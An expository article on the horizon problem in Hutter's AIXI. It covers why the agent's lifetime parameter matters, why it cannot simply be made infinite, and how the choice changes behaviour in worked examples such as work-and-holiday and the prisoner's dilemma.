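# The horizon problem in AIXI: choosing a lifetime for a universal agent

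## AIXI and the lifetime in its definition

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent starts out knowing only that some computer program could generate its surroundings. It learns from experience which surroundings it is in, and in each round it takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and researchers use it as a standard for measuring agents that computers can run. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls it the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, places Universal AI, the theory around AIXI, at the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

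Hutter's definition of AIXI sums rewards up to some cycle m, which he calls the agent's lifetime, but the theory doesn't specify its value. Removing m can create another problem, because a sum of rewards over an endless future can diverge. The horizon problem is the question of which m to choose, or what to replace it with.

### Cycles, histories and environments

The agent and environment interact in cycles. In cycle k the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_k$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the example of an agent that plays one chess game after another, one move per cycle, with a reward of 1 at the end of each game it wins and 0 at all other times. Such an agent would play very badly if it maximized only its next reward, because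 most moves earn 0 no matter how good they are.

The history before cycle k is the string $a_1e_1 \ldots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}$, or $ae_{<k}$ for short. A policy maps every possible history to an action. An environment $\mu$ maps every history and the action just taken to probabilities for the next percept, written $\mu(e_k \mid ae_{<k}a_k)$. Multiplying these probabilities over n cycles gives the probability of a string of n percepts, given the agent's actions. Hutter calls such distributions chronological, meaning that a percept may depend on anything that has already happened but not on future actions.

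This notion of environment is very permissive. Most work on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) assumes a manageable set of states that the agent visits repeatedly. Here the state is the whole history, so no state ever recurs.

### AImu and the backward calculation

Suppose for now that the agent knows the true environment $\mu$. AImu is the agent whose policy maximizes the expected value of $r_1 + \ldots + r_m$ in that environment. The *value* of a policy at a given history is the expected sum of the rewards still to come, $r_k + \ldots + r_m$, if the agent follows that policy from there on. Write $V^*_{k,m}$ for the value of the best policy. Hutter obtains it from a recursion:

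$$V^*_{k,m}(ae_{<k}) = \max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \left[\, r_k + V^*_{k+1,m}(ae_{1:k}) \,\right] \mu(e_k \mid ae_{<k}a_k)$$

The expected value of an action is the average, under the probabilities in $\mu$, of the next percept's reward plus the value of the longer history that results. The value of a history is the highest expected value among the available actions.

The trouble is that each value depends on the values one cycle later, which depend on the values one cycle later again. Hutter stops the regress with a starting rule:

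$$V^*_{m+1,m}(ae_{1:m}) = 0$$

No reward counts after cycle m, so in cycle m the bracket contains only $r_m$, and the agent can calculate the value of every history that might precede that cycle. It uses those values to calculate the values for cycle m − 1, then m − 2, and so on back to the present. Because the calculation starts at the end of the agent's lifetime, m must be specified first.

Without the starting rule, the recursion can have more than one solution. Suppose the first action leads into one of two rooms, left or right, with no exit and no reward in either. Values of 0 everywhere satisfy the recursion. So does a value of 1 for every history in the left room and 0 for every history in the right room, because with no rewards, the value at each cycle equals the value at the next. Under the second solution, the agent would choose the left room even though it gives no reward. With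 a finite m, the starting rule eliminates this solution.

Writing out the recursion in full gives the agent's action in cycle k as a single expression:

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \ldots + r_m)\; \mu(e_{k:m} \mid ae_{<k}a_{k:m})$$

This is *expectimax*, which alternates between maximizing over actions and averaging over percepts, in the order they will occur. The lifetime determines both which reward is last in the sum and how deeply the maximizations and averages are nested.

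### A tree of two cycles

Take an environment with two actions, L and R. The table lists the rewards.

| First action | What the agent then observes | Reward in cycle 1 | Cycle 2 reward for L | Cycle 2 reward for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | white, always | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| R | green, probability ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | red, probability ½ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

With m = 1 the starting rule sets everything after the first cycle to zero. L is worth 0.5 and R is worth 0, so the agent takes L.

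With m = 2, the agent works backward from the second step. The best it can do there is 0.1 after white, 1 after green, and 0.4 after red. L is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and R is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7. The agent now takes R, although neither the environment nor the agent's knowledge of it has changed.

The example also shows why the averaging and maximizing must alternate. The plan worth 0.7 is to play R first, then L if the observation is green and R if it is red. An agent that had to commit to both actions in advance would get 0.5 from R then L, 0.2 from R then R, and 0.6 from L then L, so it would start with L.

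A lifetime of m = 2 is no more correct than m = 1. If a third cycle gave a reward of 0.2 to an agent that had started with L and nothing to one that had started with R, L would again have the higher total reward for m = 3, 0.8 against 0.7.

### From AImu to AIXI

AImu needs to know $\mu$, and a real agent in a new place does not. Hutter's remedy is to replace $\mu$ with a *universal mixture*, written $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi), which averages over all computable environments at once. Treat each environment as a program q that reads actions and prints percepts, and give it the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another thus counts about a thousand times as much. The probability that $\xi$ assigns to a string of percepts, given the actions, is the total weight of the programs that print exactly that string in response:

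$$\xi(e_{1:k} \parallel a_{1:k}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:k}) = e_{1:k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Once a program predicts a percept that fails to occur, it drops out of the sum, and this is how the agent learns.

AIXI is the expectimax formula with $\xi$ in place of $\mu$. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states this in terms of policies: AImu is an optimal policy for the true environment, and AIXI is an optimal policy for the mixture. Replacing $\mu$ with $\xi$ removes the need to know the environment but leaves the lifetime m unchanged. The web page for Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gives AIXI in one line and lists what the user must still supply: a finite set of actions and percepts, a reasonable universal computer, and "any large finite lifetime m".

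### Lifetime, horizon and related terms

The *lifetime* m is the last cycle whose reward the agent counts. The machine may well keep running after that, but the agent is indifferent to what happens then. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes the agent as presumably retired by that point.

Hutter also allows the last counted cycle to depend on the current one, and writes it $m_k$. The *horizon* $h_k = m_k - k + 1$ is the number of cycles the agent looks ahead in cycle k, counting the current one. Under a *fixed lifetime*, $m_k = m$ throughout, and the horizon shrinks by one each cycle. An agent with m = 100 looks 100 cycles ahead at the start and 3 cycles ahead in cycle 98. Under a *receding horizon*, $m_k = k + h - 1$, and the agent always looks h cycles ahead. With h = 3, it plans for cycles 1 to 3, then for cycles 2 to 4, and so on. The term "horizon"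 is used loosely in the literature. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), for instance, calls m itself the horizon.

Instead of a sharp cutoff one can let rewards count for less and less. A *discount sequence* $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3, \ldots$ assigns a weight to the reward of each cycle, and $\Gamma_k$ is the sum of the weights from cycle k onward, which must be finite. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the discounted value of a stream of rewards as

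$$\frac{\gamma_k r_k + \gamma_{k+1} r_{k+1} + \gamma_{k+2} r_{k+2} + \ldots}{\Gamma_k}$$

A fixed lifetime is the special case in which the weights are 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards. Then $\Gamma_k$ equals the horizon, m − k + 1, and dividing by it turns the total into an average without changing which action is best. Leike and Hutter use this approach to treat both cases with one formula. They set the value to 0 wherever no weight remains, which restates the recursion's starting rule.

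An agent is *time-consistent* if the plan that was best at the start is still best when the agent re-evaluates it later, in every history it might reach. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) expresses this in terms of the weights an agent gives to rewards at different ages. In every environment, the same action must be optimal at the same history whether the agent uses its weights from cycle 1 or those from any later cycle. A fixed lifetime meets this condition because the agent always counts rewards up to the same cycle m, but a receding horizon does not, because each new cycle adds a reward that the earlier plan ignored.

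The word "horizon" has a different meaning in game-tree search. Chess programs commonly search a fixed number of moves ahead, so a program with a shallow search may give up a rook merely to push the loss of its queen beyond its search depth. Hans Berliner named this the *horizon effect* in 1973, and it comes from limited computation. AIXI is assumed to have unlimited computation but still needs a horizon, because the horizon determines which rewards are included in the sum.

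### A parameter in a parameter-free theory

Hutter's 2003 article assumes that the sets of percepts and actions are finite, that rewards are nonnegative and bounded, and that the horizon m is finite. Finitely many percepts and bounded rewards ensure that the averages exist, and finitely many actions ensure that there is always a best action. Hutter writes that a finite m avoids "various technical and philosophical problems". Elsewhere in the article, he says he worried that the limit might not exist as m grows, and that computability was not his main reason for the restriction.

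He also gives sizes for an agent at least as complex as a human being that interacts through something like a video camera and a screen. An action and a percept together take about $2^{16}$ bits. The agent's current age is around $2^{24}$ cycles, or 17 million, and its lifetime is around $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, which would be 136 years at one cycle per second. There are $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and percept, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. The agent will therefore receive at most a tiny fraction of the possible percepts, and it cannot count on seeing the same one twice. It has to infer anything it learns about the later part of its life from rules it found in the earlier part.

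These are orders of magnitude for orientation, and Hutter says that he rarely relies on them. When he discusses the choice of horizon later in the same article, he gives a very different figure, $m_k = 2^{2^{16}}$, as an example of a value that might be large enough and simple enough for the exact choice not to matter. This is again $2^{65536}$, the number that was supposed to be far larger than any lifetime. Both figures are candidates for the same symbol in the same formula, although one estimates how long an agent might actually run and the other stands for "as long as anyone could want".

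This is in tension with how Hutter advertises the theory. His first paper on the subject, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), presents a "parameterless" theory and lists the horizon problem among its topics in the same abstract. The 2003 abstract uses the term "parameter-free", yet the paper's section on the horizon opens by calling the choice of $h_k$ the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. Hutter is most candid in the short version, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000). Under the heading "(Non)parameters", he writes that the system has no adjustable parameters "apart from m and unimportant details". The details are the choice of universal computer and of the action and percept sets, which he expects to matter little. He adds that m would ideally be infinite.

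"Parameter-free" can be read charitably as referring to the environment. Nobody has to tell AIXI whether it will be playing chess or driving a car, which is a real achievement of the definition. The agent can also correct the beliefs encoded in the mixture $\xi$ through experience, but the lifetime encodes which rewards it cares about, and no percept can show that it was wrong to stop counting them at cycle m. Even in the rare case where someone knows when the agent will be switched off and can tell it, the designer would still have to decide to use that date as the m in the formula.

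Recent papers often define AIXI without a lifetime m. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) define AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment and measure reward with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k cycles away counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now. The sum then converges without a last cycle. But someone still has to choose $\gamma$, and a value near 0 gives a very different agent from a value near 1.

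## Why the lifetime cannot simply be made infinite

Letting m go to infinity would avoid the arbitrary choice of a finite lifetime, because an agent that counts all its future rewards has no last cycle. But the limit could be taken of the total reward, the average reward per cycle, or the agent's choice of action, and each gives a different definition with its own problem.

### Endless totals

Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 in every cycle and another earns 1 in every second cycle. After 1,000 cycles the totals are 1,000 and 500, so the first policy is better. Over an infinite lifetime both totals are infinite, so an agent that maximizes total reward has no reason to prefer the first policy.

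Restricting the environments removes the tie. Lattimore and Hutter allow undiscounted sums provided that the expected future reward shrinks to zero over time under every policy, so that every policy has a finite total. They credit earlier work by Hutter and Shane Legg with the point that the agent then doesn't need to discount, because the environment itself can give smaller rewards later. But someone still has to decide how quickly the rewards shrink, and that decision replaces the choice of m. The restriction also excludes even a simple environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step, although AIXI is supposed to handle every computable environment.

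Finite totals also don't ensure that a best policy exists. If the agent can collect a single reward in any cycle, and the reward grows a little with each cycle it waits, then every policy that collects the reward is worse than one that waits a cycle longer.

### The long-run average

Dividing the total reward by the number of cycles keeps the values finite. In the limit as m goes to infinity, the two policies above average 1 and 0.5 per cycle, so the better one ranks higher.

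Other ties appear, though. Suppose action R always gives reward 1 and action L always gives reward 0. A policy that plays L for the first million cycles and R ever after has an average reward of 0.999 after a billion cycles. In the limit its average is exactly 1, the same as for a policy that plays R from the start. Hutter points out that changing finitely many terms doesn't affect an infinite average, so the agent may do anything in its first k cycles, for any k. So at every cycle the agent can put off good behavior for another million cycles without lowering its average.

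The limit of the average reward may also fail to exist. In his 2006 paper on discounting, Hutter gives a reward stream of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, each run twice as long as the last. The average is 5/15 after 15 cycles, 21/31 after 31 and 21/63 after 63. It keeps oscillating between one third and roughly two thirds because each new run is longer than everything before it.

Suppose the agent's first action commits it either to this stream or to a steady reward of 0.5 per cycle. With m = 31 it should choose the stream, which gives a total reward of 21 against 15.5. With m = 63 it should choose the steady reward, which gives 31.5 against 21, and with m = 127 it should choose the stream again. Ranking the options by the lowest average reward that keeps recurring favors the steady reward, while ranking them by the highest favors the stream. An infinite lifetime does not determine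 which ranking to use.

The long-run average is a sensible goal in some environments. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) look for conditions under which a single policy can reach the best possible average in every environment on some list, without knowing which one it is in. Early mistakes don't affect the long-run average if the agent can recover from them. This helps a learner, which has to make some mistakes before it knows which environment it is in. Ryabko and Hutter call an environment *value-stable* if an agent that has acted badly for k cycles can catch up with one that acted well all along, except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to k as k grows. They prove that for any countable list of value-stable environments, one policy reaches the best average in all of them.

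They also show that the condition on the loss can't simply be relaxed. In their counterexample, action a always gives a reward of 1. Action b always gives 0 in one environment. In the others it gives 2, but only after the agent has played b more times in a row than it has played a in its whole life, and only once it has played a some minimum number of times, which differs between environments. The agent now loses about k in reward when recovering from k bad cycles. To find out whether b ever gives a reward, the agent must play b for more than half its life so far, and a failed test doesn't rule out the environments with a higher minimum. If b never gives a reward, the average reward of an agent that keeps testing repeatedly falls to one half or below. If the agent stops testing, it misses the reward of 2 in some other environment.

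AIXI's mixture includes environments where the agent cannot recover from a mistake. In one of Hutter's examples, the first action sends the agent either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. Even for value-stable environments, the theorem guarantees nothing about any finite stretch of time, so an agent following its policy may still waste its first million cycles.

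### Differential gain

One way to make those million cycles count is to measure how far a policy's total runs ahead of or behind its long-run average. If g is the average, the *differential gain* is the limit of

$$r_1 + r_2 + \ldots + r_m - m\,g$$

as m goes to infinity. A policy that plays R from the start has a gain of 0. The one that begins with a million cycles of L has a gain of −1,000,000, so the ranking comes out right.

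Hutter notes that the quantity exists in environments where the agent keeps revisiting some set of states whatever it does. In more general environments it can be infinite. He accepts this because infinite gains can still be ranked, but he worries that the expression may oscillate and have no limit.

A second stream from Hutter's 2006 paper shows how this can happen. It consists of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The runs grow slowly enough for the average to settle at one half. But the stream's total minus that of a steady 0.5 per cycle is 0.5 after 1 cycle, −0.5 after 3, 1 after 6, −1 after 10, 1.5 after 15 and −1.5 after 21. An agent comparing the two would find this stream ahead at the end of every run of 1s and behind at the end of every run of 0s, by ever larger amounts. Hutter calls this "the old convergence problem in slightly different form".

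### A limit of actions

However, an agent needs only an action, not a value, and there are finitely many actions. Hutter used this fact in his first paper on AIXI to construct a limit that always exists.

Fix a cycle k and a history, and let $a_k^{(m)}$ be the action that an agent with lifetime m would take. Collect the actions for all lifetimes from m upward:

$$A_k^{(m)} = \{\,a_k^{(m)},\; a_k^{(m+1)},\; a_k^{(m+2)},\; \ldots\,\}$$

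Raising m deletes entries from the front of the list, so the set can lose members but never gain any. It also can't become empty, since the list never ends. If there are ten possible actions, the set can shrink at most nine times, and from some m onward it stays the same. The actions that remain are the intersection of all the sets:

$$A_k^{(\infty)} = \bigcap_{m \ge k} A_k^{(m)}$$

The agent with an infinite lifetime takes one of the actions that are best for arbitrarily large lifetimes, for instance the first in alphabetical order.

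In the choice between the doubling stream and the steady income, the intersection contains both actions, because each is best for infinitely many values of m. The agent can therefore still choose an action even though the averages never converge. If the intersection contains a single action, every sufficiently long lifetime leads to that action, and the ordinary limit exists. The number of actions must be finite to guarantee that the intersection is not empty. If the agent could name any whole number and the best number for lifetime m were m itself, the sets would be {m, m + 1, m + 2, ...}, and no number would belong to all of them.

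The construction has no parameter to choose. Hutter calls it mathematically elegant but gives an example in which it produces the worst possible behavior.

### Work and holidays

The agent has two actions, work and holiday. Work gives no reward. Holiday gives a reward of 1 per cycle, but only if the agent has earned it by working, with s consecutive cycles of work earning the next s² cycles of rewarded holiday. The agent knows this rule, so it is AImu and has nothing to learn.

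With a lifetime of m, the agent wants to work as little as possible while still covering the rest of its life with paid holiday. One long stretch of work is better than several short ones, because the holiday grows with the square of the stretch. So it works for s cycles and then takes s² cycles off, and together these fill its life:

$$s + s^2 = m$$

Solving for s gives $s = \sqrt{m + \tfrac14} - \tfrac12$. The total reward is s², which equals m − s:

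$$s^2 = m + \tfrac12 - \sqrt{m + \tfrac14}$$

This is the formula in Hutter's 2003 article. In the 2000 paper, Hutter gives $\sqrt{m + \tfrac14} - \tfrac12$ as the total, but this expression is the number of working cycles.

| Lifetime m | Cycles of work | Total reward | Reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0.909 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.990 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 |
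| Infinite, by the limit of actions | all | 0 | 0 |

Alternating between two cycles of work and four of holiday would give an average reward of only about two thirds per cycle, so for each finite lifetime the long stretch of work is well worthwhile. The longer the agent lives, the smaller the share of its life it has to spend working, so one would expect an immortal agent to do best.

To derive the last row, suppose an agent has worked in every cycle so far and is now in cycle k. If its lifetime m is at least k + k², its best choice is to work again. (Some lifetimes produce ties, which Hutter breaks in favor of the lower-numbered action, with work numbered 0 and holiday 1.) This holds in cycle 10 for every m from 110 upward, and in cycle 100 for every m from 10,100 upward. The intersection therefore contains only work, in this cycle and every later one, so the agent works forever and earns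 nothing.

Hutter's heading for the example is "Immortal agents are lazy". The agent never takes a day off, but it keeps putting off the reward.

The ordinary limit of the actions exists in every cycle, but the resulting policy is the worst possible one. AImu fails in this way even though it knows the rule from the start. Hutter expects that AIXI would discover the rule after trying both actions for a while and would then probably fail in the same way.

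An immortal agent has good policies available in this environment. It could work for 1 cycle and rest for 1, work for 2 and rest for 4, work for 3 and rest for 9, and so on. After 100 such rounds it would have collected 338,350 rewards in 343,400 cycles, and its average would keep rising toward 1. The long-run average would at least rank this policy above endless work. The limit of actions does not produce such a policy because it is taken separately for each cycle. Working in cycle 10 is right for a lifetime of 110, and working in cycle 100 is right for a lifetime of 10,100, but no lifetime makes it right to work in every cycle.

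### Continuity

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a condition that rules out this kind of failure. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function u, which assigns a number to a whole history, and ask when a policy with the highest expected utility exists. It does if u is *continuous*. For an endless history ω whose first n cycles are $\omega_{1:n}$, this means

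$$u(\omega) \;=\; \lim_{n\to\infty}\, \inf_{\omega' \sqsupseteq\, \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega') \;=\; \lim_{n\to\infty}\, \sup_{\omega' \sqsupseteq\, \omega_{1:n}} u(\omega')$$

where ω′ ranges over all histories that begin with those n cycles. The infimum is the lowest utility that remains possible after n cycles (or the bound it can approach), and the supremum is the highest. Both must close in on u(ω). In other words, the longer a history has run, the less the rest of it can change its utility.

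If utility is continuous, some policy is optimal. To show this, we start with an infinite sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum over all policies. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many policies in the sequence share one. Because there are also finitely many possible percepts, infinitely many of those policies agree on how to respond to each possible first percept. Repeating this for every later cycle defines a limit policy, which agrees with policies from the sequence for more and more cycles. Since utility is continuous, what happens after enough cycles hardly affects it. The limit policy's expected utility is therefore the supremum, so no policy does better.

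In the work-and-holiday environment, the list of policies is "work for s cycles, then rest for s²", with s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their total rewards are 1, 4, 9 and so on. The limit policy is to work forever, which earns a total of 0. Total reward is not continuous at the history of endless work, because after n cycles of work the agent may still end up with nothing or with n² or more. The long-run average isn't continuous here either, since after any number of cycles every average from 0 to 1 is still possible.

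With a finite lifetime the condition holds because nothing after cycle m changes the total. It also holds when the agent weights its rewards by a discount sequence with a finite sum, and Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that an optimal policy always exists for such sequences. An agent with an infinite lifetime can therefore have an optimal policy, but someone has to choose the discount.

Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, but some goals that aren't continuous have one too. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, propose scoring an action by the probability that the agent will avoid some ruinous state forever. One of their examples is an insurance company that starts with a capital of 1 and collects premiums of 0.2 per unit of time. A claim arrives every 2 units of time on average, and the average claim is 0.2. The company's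 chance of ever going bankrupt is 4% by a formula from ruin theory, so its chance of staying in business forever is 96%.

This score isn't continuous, because a company that has survived for n months can always fail later. But the chance of having survived never rises over time, so the limit policy has no late payoff to lose. With finitely many actions and percepts, a best policy therefore exists without a cutoff.

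The drawback is that rewards no longer count for their own sake. Nothing in the work-and-holiday environment can ruin the agent, so every policy would get a perfect score, including endless work. Zimmermann and colleagues say that goals of this kind should complement positive goals rather than replace them, but restoring positive goals also brings back the horizon problem.

### Hutter's conjecture

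Hutter suspected that this kind of problem occurs only in unusual environments. He calls the holiday environment "highly nonlocal in time" because whether a holiday is rewarded can depend on work the agent did arbitrarily long ago. He conjectured that AIXI with an infinite lifetime behaves correctly in every *weakly separable* environment.

He uses "separability" as a collective name for properties that make an environment easier to handle. An environment that breaks up into independent episodes, such as a series of chess games, is strongly separable. Weakly separable environments include *asymptotically learnable* ones, where the share of cycles in which AIXI acts differently from AImu on the same history falls to zero, and *farsighted* ones, where the agent's action converges as m grows.

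Hutter argues informally for the conjecture in the 2000 paper. When episodes are independent, looking beyond the current one does not change the action. He reasons that the mixture ξ comes to resemble the true environment over bounded horizons, so AIXI's actions should also stop depending on the distant future after some cycle. An infinite horizon would then do harm only before that point. He supposes that ξ's errors about cycles too distant for it to predict reliably are more or less random and have little influence on the choice. The main objection, which he also gives, is that his proof that ξ is a good approximation applies only when the agent's age is much greater than its horizon, which is never true if the horizon is infinite.

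The conjecture is also imprecise. In the 2003 article, Hutter correctly describes the work-and-holiday environment as farsighted, because the action settles on work. He also lists farsighted environments as weakly separable. Taken literally, this makes his own example a counterexample to the conjecture, at least if AIXI fails there as he expects. In the 2000 paper, he had classed the example as not farsighted and predicted that the ordinary limit of the actions would exist for weakly separable environments, a prediction he dropped in the later article. Hutter says he uses the labels in a qualitative sense, so the conjecture may mean little more than that an infinite lifetime is harmless wherever the distant future doesn't matter much. Weak separability would need a precise definition before anyone could prove or refute the conjecture.

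In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter writes that m can go to infinity for special classes of environments, but that the universal mixture belongs to none of them. He expects AIXI to be essentially independent of its parameters, including m, but says that this is unproven. Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation since. The same independence can't hold for AImu in every environment. In the work-and-holiday example, agents with lifetimes of 110 and 10,100 diverge in cycle 11, when one starts its holiday and the other keeps working. In 2003 Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would be marginal or a central topic for any AI system that plans. By 2009 he ranked the question of parameters last in importance among 28 open problems.

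## How the chosen lifetime changes what the agent does

If we know the agent's last cycle, a fixed lifetime is the right choice. As Hutter says, an agent whose lifetime m equals that cycle correctly maximizes its expected future reward. It counts every reward it can still receive and none from later cycles.

An agent with a fixed lifetime m is also time-consistent. Even a surprise doesn't make it revise its plan, because the plan already contains a response to every percept that could occur. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove that an agent that can use a new list of weights in every cycle is time-consistent exactly when its weights in cycle k are a positive multiple of the original weights from cycle k onward. With a fixed lifetime the two lists are identical, so the condition holds. But Lattimore and Hutter also object to a fixed lifetime because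 someone must know it in advance, and because questions about the agent's behavior in the very long run become meaningless when nothing counts after cycle m.

### Trying something new

An agent has a familiar action that gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. It also has an untested action that, with probability p, gives 1 in every cycle and otherwise always gives 0. Trying the untested action once reveals which.

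With n cycles left, counting the current one, the familiar action brings n/2. If the agent tries the new action and it is good, the agent gets n. If it is bad, the agent gets 0 in this cycle and returns to the familiar action for the other n − 1. Trying is better if

$$p\,n + (1-p)\,\frac{n-1}{2} \;>\; \frac{n}{2}$$

Subtracting (n − 1)/2 from both sides leaves p(n + 1)/2 > 1/2, so the condition is

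$$p > \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The agent gains nothing by waiting, because a good action is worth less the later the agent finds it. For p = 0.1 the numbers are:

| Cycles left | Expected reward if it tries | Reward if it doesn't | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.95 | 4 | refuses |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | indifferent |
| 10 | 5.05 | 5 | tries |
| 100 | 54.55 | 50 | tries |

So an agent with m = 100 tries the new action if it becomes available in cycle 91 but not if it becomes available in cycle 93, even though it has the same information about the action in both cases.

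In AIXI the probability p comes from the lengths of programs. If the programs in which the new action is good hold a share $2^{-b}$ of the remaining weight, the agent tries the action only if at least $2^b$ cycles are left, so each additional bit doubles the lifetime it needs.

Hutter derives a more general condition in his first paper on AIXI, for an agent that searches for the smallest value of an unknown function. In his example the function has two inputs, 0 and 1, and each value is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The agent tries input 0 and gets 2. The expected value of the other input is 2.5, so an agent that considers only the next cycle repeats input 0 forever. An agent with n cycles left reasons differently. If the new value is better, it keeps the gain for all n cycles, and if it is worse, it suffers the loss only once. Trying the new input is therefore better if

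$$n \times \text{expected gain} \;>\; \text{expected loss}$$

Here the gain per cycle is 1 with probability ¼, and the loss is 1 or 2 with probability ¼ each. With n cycles left, the expected gain is 0.25n and the expected loss is 0.75, so the agent tries input 1 if it has more than three cycles left. The threshold for p is 1/(n + 1) when the expected gain per cycle is p/2 and the expected loss is (1 − p)/2.

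As long as a better value remains possible, Hutter's condition holds once the lifetime is long enough. If there are infinitely many inputs, the agent tests more of them as its lifetime grows. In the short version of the paper, Hutter writes that most if not all problems of balancing exploration against exploitation vanish with a large enough horizon. The formula supports this in one respect, since a patient agent doesn't need a separate bonus for curiosity, but how much exploration is worthwhile still depends on n.

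A longer lifetime doesn't always make an agent bolder. In the examples above, a failed experiment loses the agent one cycle's reward. Suppose instead that a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but has a 10% chance of ending all rewards from the next cycle onward. The risky action gains an extra 1 now but loses, on average, a tenth of the value of the later cycles, so the agent takes it only when those cycles are worth less than 10. Calculating backward from the last cycle, six remaining cycles are worth 9.4 and seven are worth 10.4. An agent with m = 100 therefore takes the safe action for the first 93 cycles, then the risky one for the last seven or until the rewards end.

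*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a similar shift in agents with a limited budget. They seek risk when the horizon is short and become risk-neutral or risk-averse when it is long. In one example, the agent stops choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200. The paper treats this shift as a source of misalignment, because a person who cares about the longer run may make an agent reckless just by giving it a short horizon.

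### Cooperating until the last round

In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The strategy *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

When AImu plays against tit-for-tat, it knows exactly how its opponent will respond. In the last round it should defect, because defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, and the opponent can no longer retaliate. In any earlier round, defecting gains at most 2 immediately but makes the opponent defect in the next round, which lowers the agent's reward by 4 if that round is the last and by 3 otherwise. The best policy is therefore to cooperate in every round except the last.

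With m = 10, the agent cooperates for nine rounds and defects in round 10, scoring 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Cooperating throughout would give 30, and defecting throughout would give 14. With m = 11, the agent also cooperates in round 10 and defects in round 11. Both agents face the same opponent and have the same history before round 10, so their actions in that round differ only because of the extra round.

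This end effect is mild because tit-for-tat doesn't look ahead. If both players knew which round was last and reasoned backward from it, each would expect the other to defect in round 10 whatever happened before. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in round 9, or in round 8, and so on back to the first round.

Letting the lifetime go to infinity also does no harm here. In any given round, the agent cooperates if its lifetime is long enough, so in the limit it always cooperates and gets 3 points per round, the highest long-run average any policy can achieve against tit-for-tat. But in the work-and-holiday environment, the same limit makes the agent work forever without ever getting a reward.

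### When the lifetime is wrong

An agent may keep running after cycle m. Every action then has a value of zero, and the choice falls to whatever rule the designer included for breaking ties. Hutter suggests taking the first action in alphabetical order, a detail that is harmless while ties are rare. After cycle m it determines everything the agent does. (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a badly chosen mixture can make all actions tie during the first m cycles too.)

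An agent built for 10 rounds against the tit-for-tat player defects in round 10 and has 32 points at the end of that round. Suppose the game then continues for another ten rounds. If the tie-breaking rule selects cooperation, the agent gets 0 in round 11 and 3 in each of the remaining nine rounds, and finishes with 59. If the rule selects defection, it gets 1 in each of the ten extra rounds and finishes with 42. An agent built for 20 rounds would have scored 62. Most of the loss in the second case comes from the tie-breaking rule, which depends on the arbitrary order in which the two actions are listed.

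The opposite error is to stop the agent before cycle m. In the work-and-holiday environment, where s cycles of work earn s² cycles of paid holiday, an agent built for 10,100 cycles works for the first 100. If someone switches it off after cycle 110, it has had 10 cycles of holiday and collected 10 rewards. An agent built for 110 cycles would have worked for 10 and collected 100 rewards. An agent built for 1,001,000 cycles would still be working at cycle 110 and would have collected nothing.

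A lifetime that is too short can be just as bad. The agent built for 110 cycles collects its 100 rewards and is then indifferent between actions. If it runs until cycle 10,100 and breaks ties by choosing the lower-numbered action, which is work, it spends the remaining 9,990 cycles earning holidays that it never takes and ends with 100 rewards out of a possible 10,000.

In some environments, an agent loses much less when its chosen lifetime is too long. In the exploration example with p = 0.1, an agent built for 100 cycles tries the new action at once. If it stops after five cycles, its expected reward is 2.3, compared with 2.5 for an agent that stayed with the familiar action. The loss depends on how much reward the agent gives up early for later rewards it never reaches. Testing the new action once gives up at most half a unit of reward, while the worker gives up all reward for a period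 that grows with m.

### Where the lifetime makes no difference

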